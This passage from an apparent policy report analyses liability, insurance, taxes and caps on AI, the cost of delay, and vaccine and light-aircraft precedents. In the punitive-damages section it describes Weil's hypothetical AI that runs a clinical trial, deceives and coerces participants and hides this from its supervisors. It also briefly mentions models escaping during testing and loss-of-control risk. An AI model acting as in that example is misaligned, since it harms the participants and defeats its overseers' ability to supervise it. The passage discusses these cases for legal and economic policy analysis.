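Insurance adds a further cost. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, points out that a company's liability insurance often pays for injuries that the victim's own health insurance already covers, and that customers pay for the duplication through higher prices. In the example, an extra cost of about $1.13 a unit would cancel the $50 advantage of strict liability over negligence. But that comparison assumes that victims can prove negligence, which is difficult when nobody can explain why an AI system did what it did. If developers could escape every negligence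 claim, strict liability would remain the better rule until the extra cost passed $10 a unit. Investors would probably also ask for a higher return, since a large damages award could take the money they hoped to receive.

Small firms may leave the market first. If insurance and lawyers cost every developer $90 regardless of sales, that adds $3 a unit for a firm that sells 30 units and $30 a unit for a firm that sells three. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil 2025) responds to the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, who contends that differing state liability rules would put smaller developers at a disadvantage. The exit of small firms might not reduce total use of AI much, because their customers can switch to larger firms, but it would reduce the number of models.

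Liability reduces different kinds of output depending on what causes the harm. If each answer a model gives carries a small risk, damages rise with use and act like an addition to the price. *Strict Liability versus Negligence in a Market Setting* examines the case in which the harm a firm does depends on its care and not on how much it sells. Liability is then a fixed cost, and the market supports fewer firms. The risk that someone steals a model's weights, or that the model escapes during testing, is closer to this case. Liability for these risks would discourage developers from building the model at all. If they were liable only for bad answers, they could still build the model and use it in-house for research.

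Liability does not always reduce output. Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, argue that uncertainty about how courts will treat unforeseeable AI harms already discourages investment, so a clear rule could increase it. *Insuring emerging risks* (2024), a report from the Institute for Law & AI, recommends easing liability for technologies that are demonstrably safer than what they replace, such as future self-driving cars, and tightening it for AI agents. This would shift output from AI agents to the safer technologies.

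### Moving liability between developer, deployer and user

Legislators often argue about whether the developer, the deployer or the user should pay for damages, but the choice doesn't affect output if all three can pay, know the risks and can bargain. If the user is liable, they would rather pay $45 for a careful service and expect $10 of damages than pay $40 for a less careful one and expect $20. The full price is then $55, and users buy 45 units, as they do when the developer is liable. If the deployer is liable, it pays the developer $45, adds $10 to its own price to cover expected damages, and again sells 45 units.

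*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a similar result with a more detailed model. In the model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each firm over the fee. The firms can add their own safety training before they compete for customers. In the main version only the firms pay for accidents, but in an appendix the provider pays for some of them. If the law shifts part of the firms' liability to the provider without increasing the total, the provider recovers its share through higher fees, and safety spending and profits do not change.

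New liability does have real effects. It gives everyone more reason to prevent accidents, but it also makes the business less profitable, which leaves less to gain from investing in safety. The first effect is larger when safety work can prevent most of the new cost. Output falls in either case. To a first approximation, each firm in Tsoy's model sells an amount proportional to

(1 − a − w) / (2 + γ(m − 1)),

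where *a* is the cost per unit that remains even with a perfectly trained model, including unavoidable accidents, *w* is the cost of running the model, *m* is the number of firms and *γ* measures how similar their products are. With three firms, *γ* = 0.5 and *a* + *w* = 0.4, this gives 0.2. A new unavoidable liability of 0.1 lowers it to about 0.167, a fall of one sixth. If the firms already owed that 0.1 and the law moved it to the provider, the total in the numerator would be the same and so would output.

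Tsoy assumes that the firms are identical, pay for the AI according to use, and can bargain with the provider over their own safety work as well as the fee. Tsoy also assumes that enforcement is perfect, that AI lowers the firms' costs only modestly, and that accidents cost little compared with the firms' profit margins. Catastrophes are left out. These assumptions are reasonable for a travel agency whose chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, but they don't hold for an attack that would bankrupt the provider.

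Pass-through also fails when the people who pay misjudge the risk. Suppose users are liable but notice only a quarter of the harm. They think the careless service costs $45 per unit ($40 plus $5 in harm) and the careful one $47.50 ($45 plus $2.50 in harm), so they choose the careless one. They buy 55 units, as they would under negligence, but total harm is $1,100 instead of $550. Output alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a liability rule is working.

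A different failure occurs when users know the average risk but can't tell which developers are careful. In Shavell's example, diners know how common food poisoning is in a town's restaurants but not which kitchens are clean. A restaurant can't charge more for being clean, so none pays for hygiene. In the AI example, no developer takes care, the full price is $60 and users buy only 40 units. Putting liability on the wrong party can thus reduce both output and safety.

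The usual advice is therefore to place liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, and on several parties if each can prevent part of it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds that current law often does not do this. For example, a person who approves an AI agent's last step may be liable, while the designer of the faulty memory system that caused the error is not.

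A developer can use contracts to shift its legal liability to its customers, by making them promise to cover any damages it owes. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would void such promises for frontier developers. Developers could still raise their prices, so the ban would have little effect on output when customers were able to cover the damages. It would matter more when the customer was a small company that could never have covered them.

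### Developers that cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages it may owe. Bankruptcy limits what it can lose, so it has too little reason to avoid harm larger than that limit. The $100 million release imagined earlier had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $200 billion of damage. Strict liability would stop a developer that could pay the whole sum, because it would expect to pay $200 million on average. A developer worth $50 billion would expect to pay only $50 million and would go ahead.

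In the worked example, a developer that can pay only a quarter of the damages expects to owe $5 a unit if it takes no care. Taking care would cost $5 and save at most $2.50, so the developer skips it, charges $45 and sells 55 units.

| Who is liable | Do developers take care? | Full price buyers see | Units sold | Total harm | Value minus all costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | No | $40 | 60 | $1,200 | $600 |
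| Developer, under negligence | Yes | $45 | 55 | $550 | $962.50 |
| Developer, under strict liability | Yes | $55 | 45 | $450 | $1,012.50 |
| Users who judge the harm correctly | Yes | $55 | 45 | $450 | $1,012.50 |
| Users who see a quarter of the harm | No | $45 | 55 | $1,100 | $687.50 |
| Users who cannot tell which developers are careful | No | $60 | 40 | $800 | $800 |
| Developer that can pay a quarter of the damages, under strict liability | No | $45 | 55 | $1,100 | $687.50 |

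Whether a developer takes care depends on the share of the harm, *s*, that it expects to pay for. Its cost per unit is 40 + 20*s* without care and 45 + 10*s* with it, so taking care saves money only if *s* is more than one half. Below that, liability still raises the price and reduces output a little, but it does not make each unit safer.

### Weil's case for punitive damages

Weil's proposal is meant to raise that share. Nobody can collect damages after a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer or destroys the courts. But Weil expects some systems to fail in smaller ways first, and would then make the developer pay punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, for the larger risk it had taken.

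Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each. A jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion. Divided among the 100 victims, each would receive $20 million in punitive damages, on top of $100,000 for the harm they suffered.

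With this award, a developer expects to pay the full $2 billion only if every such deployment ends in a lawsuit. If one in ten did, the award would have to be $20 billion to keep the expected payment at $2 billion. The rarer the small failures, the larger the award must be, until the developer can't pay that either. Weil accepts that the proposal works badly if "warning shots", small failures that reveal a larger danger, are unlikely.

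Punitive damages could also lead developers to prevent small accidents without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Suppose that, of the $20 of expected harm per unit in the example, $5 comes from accidents the developer can pay for and $15 from catastrophes it can't. Multiplying the damages for the small accidents by four restores the incentive to take care, and output returns to 45 units. But if the developer could spend $5 per unit on a filter that stopped all the small accidents and none of the catastrophes, it would do that instead. It would then charge $45 and sell 55 units, with $825 of expected catastrophic harm. Weil would award punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest way of preventing the small harm would also have reduced the large one. This removes the reward for choosing such a filter, but if the two risks have different remedies, no damages reflect the risk of catastrophe.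 Weil sees no strong reason to expect the remedies to differ.

American law would have to change first. Punitive damages now require malice or recklessness, courts resist awards that are many times the compensation, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that such awards might violate the constitutional right to due process. Trout also expects juries' estimates of catastrophic risk to vary so much that a developer might do better to invest in lawyers than in safety. Weil replies that any regulator has to estimate the same risk, at least implicitly, before anything has gone wrong, while a jury can see how a particular system failed. This is a fair answer to the concern that juries would estimate the risk poorly, but it doesn't make their estimates predictable, and developers respond only to damages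 they can foresee.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could cover damages that a developer couldn't pay itself, and the developer would pay premiums before any accident happened. Weil would require developers to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increased. A developer that could neither buy an affordable policy nor raise enough capital to insure itself couldn't deploy the model. The requirement would also restrain developers that underestimated the danger or didn't expect any warning shots.

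The effect of insurance on safety depends on whether the insurer can check how much care a developer takes. If it can, it charges $10 a unit for a careful service and $20 for a careless one, which restores the strict-liability result of 45 units with care. If it can't, it has to charge every developer the same premium, so developers have no reason to take care. The premium is then $20 and they sell 40 units. For a developer that could pay only a quarter of its damages, this still reduces total harm from $1,100 to $800. But a developer able to pay 60% would have taken care without insurance, selling 49 units and causing $490 of harm. With insurance at the uniform premium, it would stop taking care, and harm would rise to $800 even though output fell to 40 units.

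Economists call this loss of care moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers' monitoring and pricing are enough to overcome it. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks insurers can help most with catastrophes that harm people other than a developer's customers, since customers already punish the developer for ordinary faults. But Trout doubts that the market would provide this cover on its own, and recommends a narrow legal requirement to insure against catastrophic risks through one specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers. Under the proposal, a developer could not use an insurer that it alone owns, because the risk would stay within the firm.

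Even a specialised insurer could not pay for a trillion-dollar disaster, so a requirement to insure the whole risk would amount to a ban on any model that might cause one. A proposal described in Lawfare tries to avoid that by making the other frontier developers share any damages that the responsible firm couldn't pay. This would give developers a reason to watch one another, but with only a handful of companies in the pool, the money available would be only several times what one firm could pay.

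Trout's 2024 paper instead suggests that the government insure developers and charge a fee for each large training run. Officials would set the fee by surveying experts, including the developers. To encourage honesty, they would reward answers that turned out to be more common than the respondents had predicted. The fee would work much like a tax and could discourage risky training without anyone having to collect damages after a disaster. Its main weakness is that it would depend on experts' guesses about events that have never happened.

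### Proof, outside benefits and open-weight models

Strict liability spares victims from proving carelessness, but they must still prove that the AI system caused their injury. If only half of them can, the developer in the example expects to pay for half the harm. Being careful then costs it as much as being careless, and it sells 50 units. If fewer than half can, developers stop taking care. Weil thinks many AI harms will be easier to trace to one company than the effects of greenhouse gases. For harms that courts can't assign to anyone, Erdélyi and Erdélyi propose a compensation fund, paid for at least partly by the AI industry. A fund would help victims, but it would give firms no reason to be more careful unless each firm's contributions depended on its risk.

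Yale's Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence, arguing that it takes better account of benefits to outsiders. He describes a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to steal from a cryptocurrency wallet. Under general strict liability, the developer would pay for the theft, although the same lessons help many honest people. The example supports negligence if the benefits to outsiders are large enough. Suppose each unit sold also brings $10 of benefit to people who neither buy nor sell it. The best output is then 55, the amount sold under negligence, and strict liability would reduce output below that. Negligence is the better rule whenever the outside benefit is more than $5 a unit.

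Weil responds by proposing to pay for the benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes, instead of excusing developers from liability for the harm. A $10 subsidy added to strict liability would also produce 55 units, and developers would still gain from finding ways to reduce the remaining harm. This arrangement is better in theory, but a legislature would have to know the size of the benefit. Weil would also limit strict liability to specified kinds of harm, which could exclude the programming lessons.

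The two also disagree about how liability affects safety research. Weil argues that negligence requires only established precautions, while strict liability rewards a company for inventing new ones. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, and society relies on them to discover most of those risks. Both effects could occur at once, with companies looking for ways to prevent harm but avoiding written records of how much they expect. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government or independent experts to check that developers investigate properly. An earlier article, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), gave liability a similar supporting role, and Weil wrote the "centerpiece" essay in response to it.

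Customers can avoid the higher price under strict liability by switching to an open-weight model. Suppose such a model costs $40 a unit to run, has no developer within reach of the courts and causes the same $20 of harm per unit, but customers consider it $8 worse than the commercial service. Under negligence, the commercial service costs $45 and customers stay with it. Under strict liability, it costs $55, so they all switch and use 52 units, causing $1,040 of harm. Strict liability would then put the careful supplier out of business and reduce total use by only three units from its level under negligence. In a related result from Tsoy's model, the availability of an open-weight alternative only lowers the provider's fees, but firms that adopt it generally end up with less safety because they no longer benefit from the provider's safety spending.

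Making deployers liable would close part of this gap, since a company that used the open-weight model commercially would have to count the harm among its own costs, but it would not stop criminals. Weil thinks a court could plausibly hold Meta liable if terrorists built a biological weapon with a modified version of one of its open-weight models. But if Chinese developers learned from that model, and their progress pushed OpenAI into a careless release, no court would trace the damage back to Meta. Weil accepts that open-weight release may therefore need direct regulation. Liability is also hard to enforce against foreign developers, because an American court's judgment is worth little against a company with no assets in the United States. A treaty under which the United States and China enforced each other's judgments would help, though Weil doubts they could agree on one.

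## Economic theory: taxes, permits and quotas, and the cost of delay

Liability puts a price on harm, but courts set that price only after the harm has happened. A government could instead set a price in advance by taxing compute or AI services, or it could cap the amount and auction permits for it. If officials knew every cost and every harm, the tax and the cap would give the same output. *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), by the economist Martin Weitzman, shows which does better when officials are unsure of the costs, as they must be in an industry whose costs change within months.

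### A tax and a cap when costs fall

In the market from the liability example, demand is Q = 100 − P and, with no rule, developers sell 60 units at their cost of $40 each. A tax of $15 a unit raises the price to $55 and cuts sales to 45. A cap of 45 units has the same effect, because customers will pay $55 each for that many. Then a better method cuts the developers' cost to $10 a unit.

| | Cost of $40 | Cost of $10 |
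|---|---|---|
| Units sold with a $15 tax | 45 | 75 |
| Units sold with a cap of 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Gain from hiding one unit from the tax | $15 | $15 |
| Gain from selling one unit above the cap | $15 | $45 |

Output under the tax is now higher than it was before the tax. The cap still holds, but breaking it has become three times as profitable, since a unit that costs $10 to make sells for $55. If inspectors catch one violation in ten, the fine needed to deter cheating rises from $150 to $450. A cap therefore needs stronger enforcement each time the technology improves.

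Which outcome is better depends on how the harm to outsiders grows with output. Suppose officials chose 45 units because the 45th did $15 of harm. If every unit does $15 of harm, the best output after the cost falls is 75, and the cap loses $450 by blocking 30 worthwhile units. But if each further unit does $3 more harm than the last, the 75th does $105 of harm and the best output is only 52.5. The cap then loses $112.50 by keeping output 7.5 units too low, while the tax loses $1,012.50 by letting output rise 22.5 units too high.

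Weitzman's formula covers both cases. Let *s* be the rate at which the value of a further unit falls as output grows, *h* the rate at which its harm rises, and *σ*² the variance of the cost. The expected advantage of a tax over a cap is

*σ*²(*s* − *h*) / 2*s*².

A tax is better when *h* is smaller than *s*, and the choice matters more when cost is more uncertain. In the example, *s* is 1, so a $30 surprise in cost gives the tax an advantage of $450 if the harm from each extra unit is constant, and a disadvantage of $900 if that harm rises by $3 with each unit. Bourany (2023) derives the formula in *Price vs Quantity* by treating both curves as straight lines near the planned output, so it is only a rough guide to very large changes in cost.

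Electricity use and job losses probably grow roughly in proportion to the use of AI, which favours a tax. The harm from loss of control may instead jump at a threshold, because a small gain in capability could turn a manageable system into a catastrophic one. Near that threshold *h* is enormous and a cap is better. But nobody knows where the threshold is. If it could lie anywhere in a wide range, the expected harm rises smoothly with capability and the case for a cap is weaker.

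Climate policy offers a partial parallel. Newell and Pizer compared taxes with quantity limits in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, which deals with harm from an accumulated stock, such as carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. One year's emissions change the stock only a little, so each extra tonne does about the same harm however much is emitted that year. For this reason, they found a tax several times as beneficial as a quantity limit. AI knowledge also accumulates, but a year of research can add far more relative to the existing stock than a year of emissions does, so the result doesn't readily apply to AI.

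The basic formula also assumes that costs and harms change independently. In AI, the same advance often makes a model both cheaper to run and more capable of doing damage. If the harm per unit rose from $15 to $45 when the cost fell to $10, the best output would still be 45, the level set by the cap, and the tax would allow 30 units too many. For frontier research, this seems a better argument for caps than the threshold argument, because it holds even if no one knows where the danger begins.

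### Permits that companies can trade

A government could also issue 45 permits and let companies trade them. Total output would be the same as under a fixed cap, but the permits would go to the companies that could earn the most from them. Each permit would be worth $15 at first and $45 after the cost fell. If the government auctioned the permits each year, its revenue would rise from $675 to $2,025. If it gave them to established companies, those companies would keep the money, an arrangement close to the government-approved cartel that Andreessen warned about.

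Permit trading works well for carbon because a tonne does the same harm wherever a company emits it. The blogger felipecalerof points out in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that a FLOP spent on frontier research carries more risk than one spent by a start-up. The frontier developer can probably outbid the start-up, so trading could raise the risk even if total compute stayed the same. Officials could require more permits for frontier research, but they would have to estimate how much more dangerous it is.

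They could also limit the price of permits by selling as many extra ones as companies wanted at a fixed price. If that price were $25, output in the example would rise to 65 after the cost fell, which is between the results of the tax and the cap. This limits the damage if the cap turns out to be too strict, but it gives up the certainty about output that was the reason for having a cap.

felipecalerof prefers a combination: a hard cap on each company's yearly research compute, a rising tax just below it, and a separate cap on single training runs. A company that showed it could manage faster progress safely would get a higher cap. To slow job losses, a different tax would apply to the use of AI and would rise with a model's capability. The post accepts some awkward consequences. Companies might split themselves up to get several allowances, and caps that bind only the leaders would let followers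 catch up.

### How quickly falling prices offset a tax

The fall from $40 to $10 in the example is modest by the standards of AI. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

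At that rate, the price halves in log 2 / log 13 = 0.27 years, so falling costs would offset a 100% tax in a little over three months. Costs fall faster for newer capabilities. The cost of a newly reached score falls 75-fold a year at first, which would offset the tax in about two months. After two years it falls 4.7-fold a year, which would take over five months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a slower overall rate of five- to ten-fold a year, which would offset the tax in roughly three and a half to five months. Some of the decline may also reflect investors' willingness to cover losses, in which case it could slow if they became less willing.

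The calculation applies to a tax set as a percentage of the price. A fixed tax of 30 cents on each science question would not lose its effect in this way, because the price could not fall below 30 cents. But a tax office can't easily tax a level of performance. It can tax compute or tokens, the fragments of text by which developers bill their customers, and a company can reduce what it owes on compute by using less of it for the same task. To stop the price of a given capability from falling, the government would have to keep raising the tax rate.

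Individual price cuts can be just as large. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, one of its cheaper models, by 80% (Latent Space, 2026), which would have offset a 400% tax.

Many customers use the savings to get better models instead of lower bills. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that the average price paid per token stayed roughly level during 2025 while the models people used improved. For these customers, a 100% tax would be less like a permanent price rise than a delay of a few months in getting better models for the same budget.

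### How buyers respond to price

Demirer and colleagues also made the most careful estimate so far of how customers respond to price. They used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many models. Several companies often host the same open-source model at different prices, so the researchers could compare usage without differences in model quality distorting the result. Each of their 32,539 observations records one host's sales of one model on one day. After adjusting for daily changes in each model's popularity and lasting differences between hosts, they estimated a price elasticity of −1.11, with a margin of error from about −0.7 to −1.5.

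A tax on all AI services would have a smaller effect than that figure suggests. When one host raises its price, customers can switch to another host of the same model, and OpenRouter's software automatically sends some requests to cheaper hosts. Customers could not avoid a general tax by switching hosts. Demirer and colleagues conclude that short-run demand for AI as a whole is much less elastic than their estimate. *State of AI* (2026), which used data on 100 trillion tokens from the same marketplace, also describes demand as inelastic overall, although hobbyists move readily to cheaper models.

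A tax that doubled prices would cut use by about 29% if the true elasticity were −0.5, and by about 53% if it were −1.1. The long-run response could be larger than either, because companies need time to redesign their products around a new price. A lasting tax would then cut use by more than the short-run estimates imply, if the government kept raising it as costs fell.

Lisk (2026) found that among the ten most-used products on OpenRouter over 27 weeks, a 10% price rise for one increased the use of another of the same type, open or proprietary, by about 1.3% on average. The shift between open and proprietary models was weaker. A tax on proprietary models alone might therefore send fewer customers to open-weight models than in the liability section's example, where all of them switched. But small shifts to many rivals add up, and customers might respond more strongly to a large permanent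 tax than to ordinary price changes.

None of these estimates covers training. A developer that expects the leader to win most of the market might pay a heavy tax on research compute and use almost as much as before, which is another reason to prefer a cap to a tax for research.

### Leakage between two countries

Leakage occurs when a restricted activity moves to a place the rule doesn't reach. Suppose home developers can supply a service for $40 a unit and foreign developers can supply an equivalent for $50. Without a tax, customers buy 60 units, all from home developers. If the home government taxes production at $15 a unit, the home price rises to $55, and customers buy 50 units from abroad at $50 instead. Total use falls by only 10 units. The rise in foreign production as a share of the fall in home production, which is the leakage rate, is 50/60, or 83%.

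A home cap of 45 units also leaves total use at 50, but home developers sell 45 of those units and foreign developers sell five. Leakage is then one third. In both cases the foreign cost determines customers' total use of AI, while the choice between a tax and a cap mostly determines where companies produce it. Location matters if foreign developers are less careful. If they did twice as much harm per unit as home developers, the tax would raise total harm by two thirds.

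The home government can prevent this by taxing use instead of production. Foreign suppliers would then pay the same $15 on sales to home customers, who would have no reason to switch. But a tax on use does not apply to a training run in another country.

Leakage can also occur through the supply of chips, even if no company moves. Suppose factories can make only 100 chips this year, and domestic buyers take 60. If a law limits domestic buyers to 40, the price falls until foreign buyers take the other 20. The world has as much compute as before, and leakage is 100%. This explains why the data centre moratorium bill includes an export ban, though a ban on American exports would not stop other countries from making their own chips.

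Limiting research in one country can cause less offsetting growth abroad than limiting production, because foreign developers copy the leading country's new methods and models. If the leader slows down, they have less to copy, so their progress may slow as well. They could still overtake a leader that stopped for long enough.

*Prices versus quantities across jurisdictions* (Weitzman 2019) shows that even when governments act strategically, each should choose between a tax and a cap by comparing the slopes of marginal cost and marginal benefit within its own borders. The proof assumes that surprises in different countries are independent. This assumption fits AI poorly, because a new method can cut costs almost everywhere within months.

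### When delay is worth its cost

A limit that works also postpones AI's benefits. Charles Jones (2024), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, modelled the trade-off as a choice of how long to keep using a technology that raises consumption at rate *g* but carries a constant risk *δ* of killing everyone each year. Society should continue until

*u*(*c*) / (*u*′(*c*) × *c*) = *g* / *δ*.

In this equation, *c* is yearly consumption per person, *u*(*c*) is the wellbeing it brings, and *u*′(*c*) is the extra wellbeing from a little more consumption. The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and gain less from extra income. Jones takes it to be about six in the United States today. With growth of 10% a year and a risk of 1%, the right side is ten, so society should go ahead until the left side reaches ten and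 then stop.

How long society should continue depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, society should continue for 40 years, becoming about 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the value of extra income falls faster, in a standard way that many economists consider realistic, society should stop after about four and a half years, having become 57% richer and run a 4.4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk were 2%, society should not start at all.

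Jones also finds that people should accept more risk if AI lengthens their lives, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra income does. Suppose people have a 1% chance of dying each year and discount the future by 1% a year. Halving their death rate would be worth a one-time extinction risk of up to 25%, even if their income did not rise.

In Jones's model the risk per year never changes, so waiting has no value in itself. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, let society learn. The new technology may or may not be capable of causing a disaster, and the longer none occurs, the less likely the dangerous possibility becomes. If a disaster does occur, some of the industries that have adopted the technology can't easily give it up. In simplified form, an industry should start using it when

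*b* ≥ *λ* × *μ*(*t*) × *L*,

where *b* is the yearly benefit, *λ* is the yearly chance of a disaster if the technology is dangerous, *μ*(*t*) is the current probability that it is, and *L* is the lasting loss. Suppose *λ* is 5% and *μ* starts at 40%. An industry that would lose 50 years' worth of benefits should start at once, one that would lose 100 years' worth should wait about 20 years, and one that would lose 200 years' worth should wait about 36.

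Acemoglu and Lensman find that the best path of adoption is slow at first and then accelerates. If the damage from a disaster grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt the technology more slowly. A single tax on all industries helps but can't make them adopt it in the right order. Their model applies better to AI in hospitals or banks than to frontier research, where a developer's own experiments could cause the disaster before any other industry had adopted the system.

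Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) analyses when to develop superintelligence, counting only the interests of people alive now. Bostrom compares developing it to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone alive will otherwise die. If people have 40 years left on average and safe superintelligence would give them 1,400, developing it at once gives them a higher life expectancy than never developing it, even if the chance of catastrophe is as high as 97%. When safety improves with time, many versions of the model favour developing the system quickly and then pausing briefly before using it fully.

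A simpler calculation covers much of the choice between proceeding now and waiting. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent those deaths, and the chance of catastrophe is *p*, a year's delay benefits people alive today only if it lowers *p* by more than 0.75% × (1 − *p*). If *p* is 20%, the delay must lower it by more than 0.6 percentage points. The AI Futures Project thinks an American slowdown could cut the risk from 75% to about 40%, which would justify a delay of many years. Someone who puts the total risk at 0.5% would reject even a one-year delay, because removing the risk entirely would not be enough to justify it.

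Whether future generations count matters just as much. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live and concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The two papers are compatible because they count different people, and no measurement of AI can settle who should be counted.

Estimates of lost income vary widely too. Goldman Sachs economists suggested in 2023 that AI could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth for a decade. Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) put the total ten-year gain at no more than 0.66%. In a $30 trillion economy, delaying those gains by a year would cost roughly $4.5 trillion over the decade on the first estimate and $200 billion on the second. Acemoglu's figure is probably too low now, since it predates much of AI's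 progress in software and science. At Jones's growth rate of 10% a year, the loss would be in the tens of trillions.

These sums are large, but so is the value of reducing the risk of extinction. If each life is valued at $10 million, cutting the risk to 340 million Americans by one percentage point is worth $34 trillion, more than a year's US output. On the Goldman Sachs estimate, the benefit of a year's delay would match its cost if the delay lowered the risk by 0.13 percentage points. At 10% growth, the delay would have to lower the risk by more than one point. These cost estimates are too high for a limit on research alone, because people could keep using existing models, but they leave out the lives that faster medical progress would save.

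A delay also has to come at the right time. felipecalerof argues that safety work achieves most when models are close to the dangerous level, because researchers can then study the problem directly. An early pause therefore provides extra time when it is least useful. Chips and methods also keep improving during the pause, so capability can jump when it ends. If compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, developers will have about 60% more of it after six months. A longer slowdown that covers the dangerous period avoids this problem, but cheating becomes more attractive as the gap grows between what developers are allowed to build and what they could build, as in the example of the cap.

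In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) recommend preparing for a slowdown without starting one. They work with the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Their 23 proposed measures, which they expect to be useful even if the risk proves small, include at least $84 million a year for the government's AI testing centre, better defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, and tighter controls on chip exports. If automated research later crossed a danger threshold, they would have the government encourage companies to move staff and compute from the riskiest work to safety, customers and applied science. They oppose a ban on data centres because it would also prevent beneficial uses.

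Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that they aren't certain the benefits of slowing down outweigh the downsides. They worry that governments would write the rules badly and that limits on American companies alone would help their Chinese competitors. Like many supporters of limits, they want governments to prepare, but the two groups disagree about whether there will be time to act once the danger is clear. Fist and colleagues describe a future in which large jumps in capability come every week or even every day. A government that waited for the first of those jumps before drafting its rules would be too late, so their approach works only if the thresholds and the means of enforcing them are ready beforehand. They also want the United States to build more power plants and data centres to extend its lead, which would give it more time to slow down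 but also increase the amount of compute that any later limit would have to restrict.

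## Evidence from other industries: what liability and production caps did to output

In theory, liability lowers output by adding the expected cost of harm to the price. A firm facing lawsuits can also leave the market, refuse to supply risky customers or invest in safer products. Liability changed sharply in several American industries between the 1970s and the 1990s, and firms in them responded in all three ways. Governments have also capped production of refrigerants, weapon materials and oil, with very uneven success.

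### Childhood vaccines

*What Spurs Production and Innovation in the Vaccine Industry?* (Kim, Demir and colleagues, 2023) reports that US lawsuits against three makers of the combined vaccine for diphtheria, pertussis and tetanus (DPT) rose from 4 to 73 between 1980 and 1984. The average claim rose from $10.8 million to $46.5 million. By 1986, only two companies still made DPT for the American market, and polio vaccine and the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine (MMR) had one maker each. Lederle, one of the two DPT makers, charged $11.40 a dose that year and set aside about $8 of it for lawsuits. A dose had cost less than a dollar four years earlier.

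In the mid-1980s, lawyers and economists disagreed about how much liability was harming the vaccine supply. Regulation's *Vaccines and Product Liability* (1985) warned that vaccines could become "sporadically or entirely unavailable", while the National Academies' *Vaccine Supply and Innovation* (1985) pointed out that hardly anyone had tried to measure the effect. Manning (1996) estimated that by 1985 the change in liability had reduced the number of children properly immunised with the DPT and polio vaccines by about one million.

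Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which took full effect in 1988. Under the act, people injured by a covered vaccine seek compensation from a federal fund and can sue the maker only in limited circumstances. A tax on each dose pays for the fund. The tax was $4.56 for DPT, $4.44 for MMR and 29 cents for oral polio vaccine.

Kim and colleagues compared the distribution of four vaccines covered by the act with that of about a dozen others from 1980 to 1995. After the act, makers distributed about 4 million more doses a year of each covered vaccine than the comparison predicted. Prices did not clearly fall, probably because the new tax replaced much of what companies had been setting aside for lawsuits. Output seems to have risen because companies now knew what injuries would cost them.

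With only four covered vaccines, an unrelated change affecting one of them could distort the result. In 1989, after measles outbreaks, American health officials recommended a second dose of MMR. About 4 million children were born in the country each year, so the second dose could explain up to a quarter of the total increase of 16 million doses, or more while older children were also getting it.

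Demand mattered more than liability. When Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began paying for hepatitis B and flu vaccines, output of those vaccines rose by as much as 20 million doses a year. Companies also started about three more clinical trials a year for each vaccine, whereas the liability act had no clear effect on trials. AI developers have fast-growing demand and willing investors, so strict liability might slow the growth of their output without stopping it.

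### Light aircraft

American manufacturers shipped about 18,000 small aircraft in 1978 and 928 in 1994. That year, Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which bars most lawsuits against the maker of an aircraft with fewer than 20 seats once the aircraft is 18 years old. Shipments then tripled, to 2,816 in 2000, according to *General Aviation* (2001), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor. In the General Aviation Manufacturers Association's *Annual Industry Review*, an executive at Cessna, the largest maker, said the act had "literally brought the light aircraft industry back to life".

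Prices fit the theory less neatly. A new single-engine piston plane cost about $25,000 in 1975 and nearly $112,000 in 1990, as expected when liability is rising. But the average price of a piston plane kept rising after the act, from $162,000 in 1994 to $220,000 in 1999, an increase of 25% after inflation. Manufacturers told GAO that they were building more advanced planes, so the price of a comparable plane might have fallen.

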